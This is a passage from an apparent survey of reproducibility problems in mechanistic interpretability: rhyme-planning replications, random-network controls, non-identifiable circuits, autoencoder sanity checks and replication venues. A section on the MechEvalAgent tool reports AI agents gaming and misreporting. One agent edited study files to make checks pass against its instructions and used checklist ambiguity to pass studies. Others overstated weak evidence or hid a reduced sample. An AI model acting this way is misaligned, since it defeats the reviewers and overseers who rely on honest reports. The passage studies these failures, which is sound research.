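The models had features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the team held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features seem to work partly through later features that select the article. This is good evidence of planning, though only one word ahead.

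The results for couplets were more mixed. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. Near the end of the second line, the larger models copied information from the end of the first line, where features represented the sound to rhyme with. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced those features with ones for another sound, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases.

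This is forward planning by their definition. But changing the sound recorded at the end of the first line is similar to changing the line's last word, and a model that improvised its rhymes would also respond to that change. Backward planning would be better evidence that the model had prepared for a particular rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model prepared for a new rhyme while writing the second line. The model wrote one version of the line with the new rhyme injected and one without. They then removed the last word of each version and had the steered model complete both. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after the first version, but it was about equally likely to do so after either. A few circuits did contain features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen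 conclude that even the larger Qwen3 models seldom plan far ahead.

This study used a separate transcoder for each layer, although Jacopin describes it as a reproduction of rhyme planning with cross-layer transcoders. It found no strong backward planning in couplets. Its results support the claim that planning grows with scale, but they don't reproduce the full result from Claude.

### Why the open results are not a refutation

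The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the outcome.

| | Original study | Jacopin | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters |
| Transcoder | Cross-layer, 30 million features | Cross-layer, at most 2.5 million features | One per layer |
| How the team found rhyme features | Traced back from a completed line | Searched for features that promote rhyming words | Searched for features that respond to a shared sound |
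| Where intervention changed the rhyme | Newline | At or next to the final token | End of the first line, mainly in the larger models |

Jacopin's search favours features that push the model to produce a word immediately. A planning feature might not do this, since a model that plans to end a line on "rabbit" must not produce the word until then. He also checked every feature active at the newline and found no concentration of features promoting the coming rhyme. But he again judged features by the words they promote, so this check could miss a plan in a more abstract form.

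His interventions at the final token also differed from the original in that the features he suppressed there were already inactive. Pushing an inactive feature below zero adds the opposite of the feature's direction to the model's computation and removes nothing. None of the seven combinations therefore tested the effect of removing an active plan for a word.

The patching result is the strongest evidence against a plan at the newline because it does not depend on the choice of features. But the test was run only on a model with 2.6 billion parameters, and planning may appear only in larger models. Jacopin therefore describes the newline plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted. Since patching needs no transcoder, the same test could be run on larger open models to show whether the newline begins to matter at some size.

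Differences in transcoder quality complicate comparisons between model sizes. In Jacopin's experiments, the largest relative effect varied by more than six orders of magnitude between combinations of model and transcoder, and depended more on the transcoder than on the model. On two matched tests, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed a stronger effect than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, although all of these effects were too small to change the text.

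The results also depended on which feature was injected and how strongly. The best injection strength ranged from 1 to 25, so no single guess could have replaced the value missing from the original report. Injecting a different feature for the same rhyme group increased one effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Published results that rely on one hand-picked feature may vary just as much without readers being able to tell.

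Open materials also let researchers find mistakes. Jacopin had earlier reported that rhyme features were active at the final token, but his code had read the activations from the wrong point in the layer. At the right point, they were exactly zero. He caught the error by checking whether the transcoder could reproduce the layer's output. The test in which models wrote whole lines also improved after reviewers for the BlackboxNLP workshop asked how small an effect it could detect. Outsiders can't run checks like these on the Claude result.

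### A public tool for tracing features

Part of the problem was that the original tracing software was not public. In 2025 Michael Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, an open library that applies Anthropic's tracing method to open models. Hanna and Ameisen used it with public transcoders for Qwen3. Given a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, it produces a graph in a standard form:

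1. The nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features and the possible output tokens.
2. Each edge has a weight, which is the amount that one node directly adds to another. If a "Texas" feature adds 0.6 to the activation of an "Austin" feature, the weight is 0.6.
3. The user can then change a feature's activation and run the model again to test what the graph suggests.

Two teams with the same inputs can therefore calculate the edges in the same way. Other programmers can also check their own code against the library. Jacopin did this with his software, and all 90 of the top features he checked matched, with errors of about one part in a million.

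The library leaves some steps to researchers. Hanna and Ameisen still grouped similar features and named them by hand. The edge weights also treat the model's attention pattern as fixed, so they leave out any feature that works by changing that pattern. The Qwen3 rhyming circuit depends on features near the end of the second line that direct attention back to the first, so the team had to test that step separately.

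The choice of transcoder also affects the graph. Every transcoder leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, which the graph represents as error nodes. Shi and colleagues report that, on an 18-layer model, paths that avoided error nodes accounted for 61 per cent of the influence on the output with a cross-layer transcoder, but 37 per cent with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. A graph for an open model may therefore miss a mechanism because the model's transcoders are less complete, even if the software works perfectly.

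Even so, some findings from closed models also appear in open ones. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for questions needing two steps of reasoning look similar in Gemma 2 2B and in Claude, a far larger model.

### The same steps in ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated one of these two-step findings without a dictionary. In the original study, Claude answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas and then Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced the answers through individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks.

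They scored each neuron v on an input x as

score(v) = v(x) · ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation and m is the sum of the model's five highest output scores. The derivative comes from a simplified copy of the model, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones that match the original on this input. The neuron's score estimates how much it contributes to the output, and the team kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the total.

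For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The team picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups of features in Claude. Changing the activations of five of the six groups, all except the one for the general idea of a state, changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

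The researchers knew the original categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, which makes the match with Claude less striking. They also chose an intervention strength between −4 and 4 for each group. The interventions show that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but a different selection from the same 257 might have led to a different account of the steps.

In a test that involved less selection, Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore seems to help with the step from a state to its capital in general, not just in the Dallas example.

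Neurons also make the finding easier to check because they are part of the model. Researchers don't need to train a dictionary, whose features could vary with the random seed. Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can test the same neuron, whereas outside researchers still can't access the corresponding features in Claude.

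## Random-network controls and explanations that are not unique

Even on an open model, reproducing a result is weak evidence if the method would also produce a finding from an untrained network. Researchers can test for this with a random-network control, which runs the full analysis on a network with random weights.

In a well-known example of this problem from neuroscience, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to depend on the photographs. The analysis tested many small volumes of tissue without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond.

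*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025 and later revised, describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The team gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the team deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and doesn't expect them to remain significant after correction.

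A simple probe also predicted sentiment from the random network's activations. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove that result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. Even with random weights, BERT gives a word the same starting vector each time, and the random layers don't erase all the differences between words, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb". The probe can use that difference, even though it comes from the text and not from anything the network learned.

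### Testing against randomised networks

The paper therefore recommends comparing a finding with results from randomised networks as well as with guessing. The test has three steps.

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record its score, T_obs. For a probe, this could be its accuracy.

2. Make B randomised versions of the network, repeat the whole analysis on each one and record the scores, T_null.

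3. Calculate

   p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T_null ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so at least 20 are needed to get below 0.05.

The team tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
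|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia 160M | Better even before the first layer | The final layers are better |

Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have detected it. Randomised networks are also hard to beat on this task, because the words alone reveal a lot about whether a review is positive.

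The geography test used a different control that kept the trained starting vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The starting vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, which fell to about 38 per cent after they passed through the random layers. This control measures what training the later layers adds. Measuring the effect of training as a whole requires randomising every weight, so a team repeating the test would need to know which weights the first team had randomised.

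### Four kinds of failure

A random-network control catches only some mistakes. The same paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can go wrong.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the finding depends on chance in the sample or the analysis | The uncorrected correlations in the random BERT | Resampling and corrections for multiple tests |
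| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A unit that responds to something missing from Network Dissection's list of concepts | Reporting how well the best explanation fits |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two attention heads, either of which is enough to produce a behaviour | Restricting the permitted explanations or trying more interventions |
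| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A researcher finds that a probe can read sentiment from a layer and reports that the network computes sentiment there | Random-network controls and narrower claims |

The team considers non-identifiability the most fundamental of these, and illustrates it with a tiny network like the one ACDC failed on. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node is enough on its own, so three circuits are perfectly faithful: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B would leave the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

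Different interventions can distinguish these circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0 because it leaves A out. The circuit containing only A fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1 instead, so only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. The researcher knew which interventions to try in this example, but finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem.

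### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on randomised versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight with a random value, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Another did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. In a further control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

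A language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. For the largest Pythia model, scores were about the same whether the model was trained or randomised, while scores for the control with inconsistent vectors were close to chance. The smallest randomised models, however, scored lower than their trained counterparts.

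Many features of the random networks seem to respond to just one or a few tokens. Such a feature is easy to describe, and a random network can supply it because each word keeps its own vector. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

Here p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, measured over the passages that activate it most. The entropy H is 0 if a feature responds to only one token and about 2.1 if its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later features respond to something more general than a word. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

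The control with inconsistent vectors also had high entropy, so high entropy does not prove that a feature is abstract. The later layers of the trained models stand out because their features respond to many different tokens and still have descriptions that predict where they are active.

A good average description score is therefore not evidence that training produced the features. The result does not show that the features of trained models are artefacts, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. Two features can be equally easy to describe even if one responds to the word "court" and the other to legal arguments. Other measures, including the share of features that recur across autoencoder seeds, do distinguish trained networks from random ones.

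### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. One baseline froze the decoder at its random starting values during training, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder learn but kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

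They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on four standard tests, but this is mainly true of the soft-frozen one. In one comparison, the trained autoencoder explained 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, the soft-frozen one 79 per cent, and the two frozen baselines 58 and 60 per cent. Another test uses features to edit what a model says about a city, for example changing Paris's country to Japan while leaving its language as French. The trained autoencoder scored 0.72 out of 1, the soft-frozen one 0.73, and the frozen baselines roughly 0.6.

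The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction leaves 36 per cent of a feature's squared length free to point elsewhere, so the feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. The encoder could also learn freely.

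The evidence is stronger for a test that picks the single feature that best detects a concept, such as a text's sentiment. At one setting, the autoencoder with a frozen random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones. Good reconstruction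 therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

### Counting the explanations of one network

Comparing a finding with a random baseline cannot show whether a different explanation would have fitted equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Three of the four researchers also worked on the study of how circuits vary between prompt samples. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

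They searched for explanations in two ways. The first was to test every possible circuit and keep the 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

Second, the team started with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that carried out its steps. To check a candidate, they copied the neurons' activations from one input to another and compared the output with the formula's prediction. They tried only two formulas and found 159 ways of placing the steps on neurons that passed every check, including some for each formula.

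Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network, the team matched two formulas that amount to "at least one, and not both" and "neither both nor none". Both used the same neurons and differed only in which activations counted as 0 and which as 1, so few people would call them incompatible. But the same network also had two different neurons that could each serve as the "at least one" step, and explanations that choose different neurons do disagree about location.

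As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation of its circuits, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model that performs many tasks might be less ambiguous than a network that performs one. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each, which made them about as small as the XOR network.

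### When the translation does the work

The second search is a simple case of causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for interpretability and a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as noting which name appears twice in a sentence. They then replace the value of one step with its value from another input, make the corresponding change in the network and check whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they agree.

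Making "the corresponding change" requires an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most studies use linear maps, but the theory also allows nonlinear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be perfectly matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

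One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough map can in effect compute the answer itself and achieve a perfect match by selecting activations that make the network produce that answer.

In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on the indirect object identification task with language models that had random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match, so the map's complexity does carry some information about the network. However, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store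 some of it in other ways.

### Five responses and their weaknesses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends routinely reporting uncertainty and using controls. This takes little compute for probes but more for sparse autoencoders, because each randomised network needs a new one. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for each autoencoder, so even 20 randomised networks would take about 240 hours. A more serious weakness is that neither practice resolves non-identifiability. If ACDC keeps the same one of two interchangeable heads in every resample, the result will look certain.

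Researchers could state the assumptions meant to make an explanation unique. They would declare which questions it has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. If several explanations still fit, they would report all of them. But researchers can choose assumptions that favour the explanation they prefer, and the only safeguard is that readers can see the choice. A declared assumption, such as linearity, may also be false.

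Matching the claim to the causal evidence prevents overclaiming, as Joshi and colleagues' refusal example shows. But a claim limited to the tested conditions may be too narrow for a developer worried about new jailbreaks. Causal evidence can also support two rival claims at once, as when both XOR formulas passed every intervention test.

*Look for what stays the same.* Hu and colleagues start from the premise that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it, and propose five principles based largely on the history of neuroscience:

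1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of them predict how people categorise it.
3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch from singing, yet birds with permanent damage to it recover their song. The temporary silencing must therefore have disrupted other regions too.
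4. Work out how the roles depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a region that prepares movements in mice, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides it did not, which suggests that either side can restore the other.
5. Look for what remains constant across seeds, tasks and models, and reconsider the choice of unit accordingly.

They illustrate the fifth principle with circuits whose algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components changed, and with the reproducible subspaces of sparse autoencoders. But a description can be stable because it is vague. "This circuit computes XOR" is true of all 85 perfect circuits, but it only restates the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain.

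One view is that explanations should be judged by their usefulness, so it doesn't matter if several fit, provided they help people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds in the dispute over the subspace illusion. They also point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions.

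However, rival circuits that make the same predictions may make different ones once someone intervenes on the network. In the network with nodes A and B, the circuit containing only A predicts the output correctly for every input. But if a developer relied on that circuit and switched off A to stop the behaviour, the behaviour would continue through B.

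## Reporting standards, replication tracks and automated re-execution

Running a random-network control on someone else's finding can take days and seldom leads to a publication. Reproducibility studies rarely propose a new method or beat a record, so they do badly on novelty, which is how machine learning papers are usually judged. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason for creating a way to publish them. Two venues opened official tracks for such studies in 2026.

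### Two replication tracks

BlackboxNLP is a workshop on interpreting language models. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results and add something to them, such as random baselines, effect sizes or tests on new models and datasets. The organisers also ran a Reproducibility Challenge, for which BlackboxNLP (2026) lists four themes:

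1. Baselines: give the simple or random methods in the original comparison a better chance of winning.
2. Ablation: remove parts of the *method*, rather than parts of the network, to find out which ones produce the result.
3. Generalisability: try other models, tasks or software.
4. Evaluation: use other metrics, or ask people whether the method is useful in practice.

The other track is at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which has incorporated the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), a community project started in 2018. It covers all of machine learning, not just interpretability. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They can report confirmations, partial replications or failures, so a careful study that only confirms a result has a clearer place here than at BlackboxNLP, where submissions under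 every theme are expected to extend the original work.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) limits the track to studies of work published since 2025. That appears to rule out new replications of knowledge neurons or the IOI circuit, although researchers still build on both. The BlackboxNLP call has no such limit.

It is too early to say which findings held up. NeurIPS planned to announce its accepted papers on 7 October 2026, and the BlackboxNLP workshop meets at the end of that month.

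### Re-execution by an AI agent

Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a tool built on the coding assistant Claude Code that runs the code of interpretability studies and fills in a 23-item checklist.

1. **Collect the materials.** The tool needs the research plan, the code and data, a guide to the code, and the final report. For studies by human researchers, the plan comes from the published paper.

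2. **Check coherence (nine items).** Agents compare the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another.

3. **Check reproducibility (eleven items).** One agent runs the code block by block. Another repeats the study from the plan and code in a fresh session, without seeing the report. A third compares the new results with the original ones and allows a difference of 5 per cent.

4. **Check generalisability (three items).** An agent tries the finding on a new model and new data, and tries any new method on a similar task.

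The tool does all this three times, and a study passes an item only if it passes in every run.

The team tested it on 30 projects. Human researchers had carried out ten of them, including ROME, and AI agents had carried out the other 20. In ten of their projects, the agents had tried to repeat known results, including the IOI and Greater-Than circuits. In the other ten, they had explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The table gives some of the failure rates.

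| Checklist item | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| The report gives error bars or significance tests | 80.0% |
| The code runs without errors | 73.3% |
| The code correctly computes what the report describes | 66.7% |
| No block of code duplicates another | 63.3% |
| The new figures are within 5 per cent of the originals | 36.7% |
| The code carries out every step of the plan | 23.3% |
| The finding holds in at least one example on a new model | 10.0% |
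| The new conclusions match the originals | 3.3% |

At least one reproducibility item failed in 93 per cent of projects, but that figure includes duplicated code and errors that the original agent had fixed in its next block. The more informative fifth and last rows show that the numbers changed by more than 5 per cent in 11 projects and the conclusion changed in only one.

In one project on acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. In another project, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" an IOI circuit that kept −4.2 per cent of the model's margin, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The team suspects that the agent remembered the published result.

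The low failure rate on new models is weak evidence that the findings generalise, because the agent had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset and needed only one working example. If each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, three independent attempts would produce at least one success 87.5 per cent of the time.

#### Agreement with human reviewers

Three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklist by hand, with one reviewer per project, and took 2.2 hours on average. They agreed with the tool on 89.3 per cent of coherence items, 80.6 per cent of reproducibility items and 81.1 per cent of generalisability items.

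Two reviewers can agree this often without finding the same faults, because most projects pass most items. Of the coherence failures that either the tool or the human reported, both reported 66 per cent. The figure was 35 per cent for reproducibility and 14 per cent (one in seven) for generalisability. Only one person reviewed each project, so it is unknown whether two people would have agreed more.

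The paper reports 51 problems that the tool found and the humans had missed, but the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 68. Some of these problems are differences of opinion. For example, the tool and the humans agreed about duplicated code in only 30 to 40 per cent of projects.

The team also tested a version that read only the final report. Its judgements matched the humans' on 84.7 per cent of coherence items, almost as many as the full tool's, but on only 26.4 per cent of reproducibility items. Running the code therefore matters much more for judging reproducibility than for judging coherence.

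#### Repeating the original mistake

In early runs, the tool's agent sometimes edited a study's files to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and limits on file access mostly stopped this, but the agent still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. It also tended to use any ambiguity in the checklist as a reason to pass a study.

A more basic problem is that re-execution can reproduce an error. If a plan uses the same data to select neurons and to measure their effect, an agent that follows the plan will get the same inflated effect, and the close match will count in the study's favour. Rerunning Jacopin's early code for the rhyme-planning study would have returned the same wrong activations. None of the 23 items requires a random-network control or a search for rival explanations.

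In the projects by AI agents, the same model did both the research and the replication. Hiding the report stops the replicating agent from copying the conclusion, but it could still misread an ambiguous plan the same way the original agent did.

Using several independent teams helps with this, but it can leave the outcome unsettled. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports on a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from another large machine learning conference. An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51 per cent of the papers, and 23 per cent had at least one falsified or contested claim. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. According to Hugging Face (2026), which ran the challenge, a full falsification earned as many points as a full reproduction, so participants had no reason to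 prefer a positive result. These rates cover all of machine learning, and interpretability papers could do better or worse.

### A proposal for continuous auditing

A single review, by a person or an agent, also can't take account of evidence that arrives later. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the example of two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of small network works. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. They propose a system with three parts:

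1. A public platform where researchers can post and discuss replications, negative results and small corrections that would not fill a paper.
2. Guidelines that the community derives from this material and keeps revising, such as running every method on a random network, or trying several sets of corrupted prompts when patching.
3. A record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that a change to one of them triggers a warning about the claim.

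The third part would have been useful for ROME. When Hase and colleagues undermined the argument that ROME's edits confirmed where GPT stores facts, such a system could have alerted everyone who relied on that argument.

Lan and colleagues also suggest calculating a probability for each claim from the evidence behind it, with people checking the results. This probability could easily look more precise than the evidence allows, because someone has to decide which experiments are relevant to the claim.

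The main obstacle is participation. Researchers already discuss each other's results on forums and social media, and a new platform is of little use until enough of them move there. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no users yet. They also deliberately avoid setting specific rules, partly because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, so their proposal does not specify what researchers should report. By contrast, one of their precedents, published in 2001, lists the minimum information biologists should report about a microarray experiment.

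### What preregistration can fix

Lan and colleagues also want audits to establish whether researchers preregistered their hypotheses, which means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the criteria for success before seeing the results. Preregistration mainly prevents people from adjusting a test to fit its outcome. In several studies discussed in earlier sections, researchers made choices after looking at the data, including Yavuz's cut-off of 4 for the margin and Jacopin's stricter way of counting rhymes. Both disclosed this, but without a registered plan a reader can't tell how many other cut-offs would have given a different answer.

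Registering a plan does not fix a poor one. A team could register "accuracy above 95 per cent" as its criterion for a bird neuron, and neuron 212 would pass, although it is barely more accurate than a neuron that never switches on. Registration also does not ensure that two reasonable plans give the same result. Two teams could each register a different one of the thousands of combinations of settings in *Explanation Multiplicity*, follow it exactly and still report circuits in different parts of the network.

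Preregistration is hard to enforce when the model is public. Anyone can run an analysis on GPT-2 in private, see the result and register the plan afterwards. A prediction about a network not yet trained, such as one to be trained from a new seed, is much more convincing.

### Features in system cards

These standards matter most when somebody relies on a finding to decide whether a model is safe to use. Developers publish system cards that describe a model and how they tested it, and some of these cards draw on interpretability. Lan and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of interpretability's practical value for steering.

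If a model's weights are private, other researchers can at most use its card to run a similar test on an open model. The card would have to specify the layer, the type of dictionary, the rule for selecting features, the prompts and the strength of each intervention. Even one missing value can cause a lot of trouble, as it did in the rhyme-planning replication.

If a card reports that suppressing a feature changed the model's behaviour, readers who can't repeat the experiment also need to know how many features the team tried and what happened when it suppressed random features. These numbers would help them judge the result. To check the reported figures, an outsider would need access to the model, or the developer would have to run an analysis that outsiders had planned.

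### A reporting record for the bird neuron

The table extends the example from the first section to show what a full record for neuron 212 might look like. All values are invented.

| Entry | What the team reports | What the entry guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The neuron detects birds, and removing it impairs bird recognition | Readers assuming that no other neuron does the same |
| Model version | Architecture, training data, and a download link and checksum for the weights | A second team testing different weights |
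| Layer and index | Layer 4, neuron 212; largest value over all positions, read after the activation function | Reading a different quantity under the same name |
| Data | 10,000 listed photographs for selection, 10,000 new ones for testing, and 1,000 drawings | Circular analysis, and labels that fit only one kind of picture |
| Score | Jaccard similarity of 0.43 on the selection set and 0.38 on the test set; best of 500 neurons; runner-up label "sky", 0.29 | Measures that make a rare concept look easy to detect, and lucky winners of a long search |
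| Threshold | "On" above 3.1, the top 5 per cent of values; a find at 0.30 or more; the team set both rules before scoring | Cut-offs that fit the result |
| Seeds | In five retrained networks, the best bird neuron scores 0.34 to 0.41, each time at a different index; "bird" wins 94 of 100 bootstrap runs | Accidents of one training run or one sample |
| Controls | In 20 networks with random weights, the best of 500 neurons scores at most 0.11; removing a random neuron from layer 4 leaves bird accuracy at 89 per cent | Methods that always find something, and damage that any neuron would cause |
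| Intervention strength | Bird accuracy is 90 per cent normally, 78 with the activation at zero and 80 with its value from a photograph without birds | Interventions that nobody can repeat, and effects that appear only at abnormal values |
| Rival units | Neuron 87 has a correlation of 0.8 with neuron 212; removing it alone lowers bird accuracy to 81 per cent | Mistaking one of several similar neurons for the only one |

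The last entry serves the same purpose as the first of the five diagnostics for hallucination neurons, and adds the ablation that those diagnostics lacked. Removing neuron 87 does nearly as much damage as removing neuron 212, so the record supports calling 212 a bird neuron, but not the only one.

The seeds entry also limits the claim, because networks trained like this one seem to develop a bird neuron reliably, but not at the same index. The random-network control is weaker than it looks, because although none of the 20 random networks came close to 0.43, 20 are only just enough for a p-value below 0.05. A p-value below 0.01 would require at least 100.
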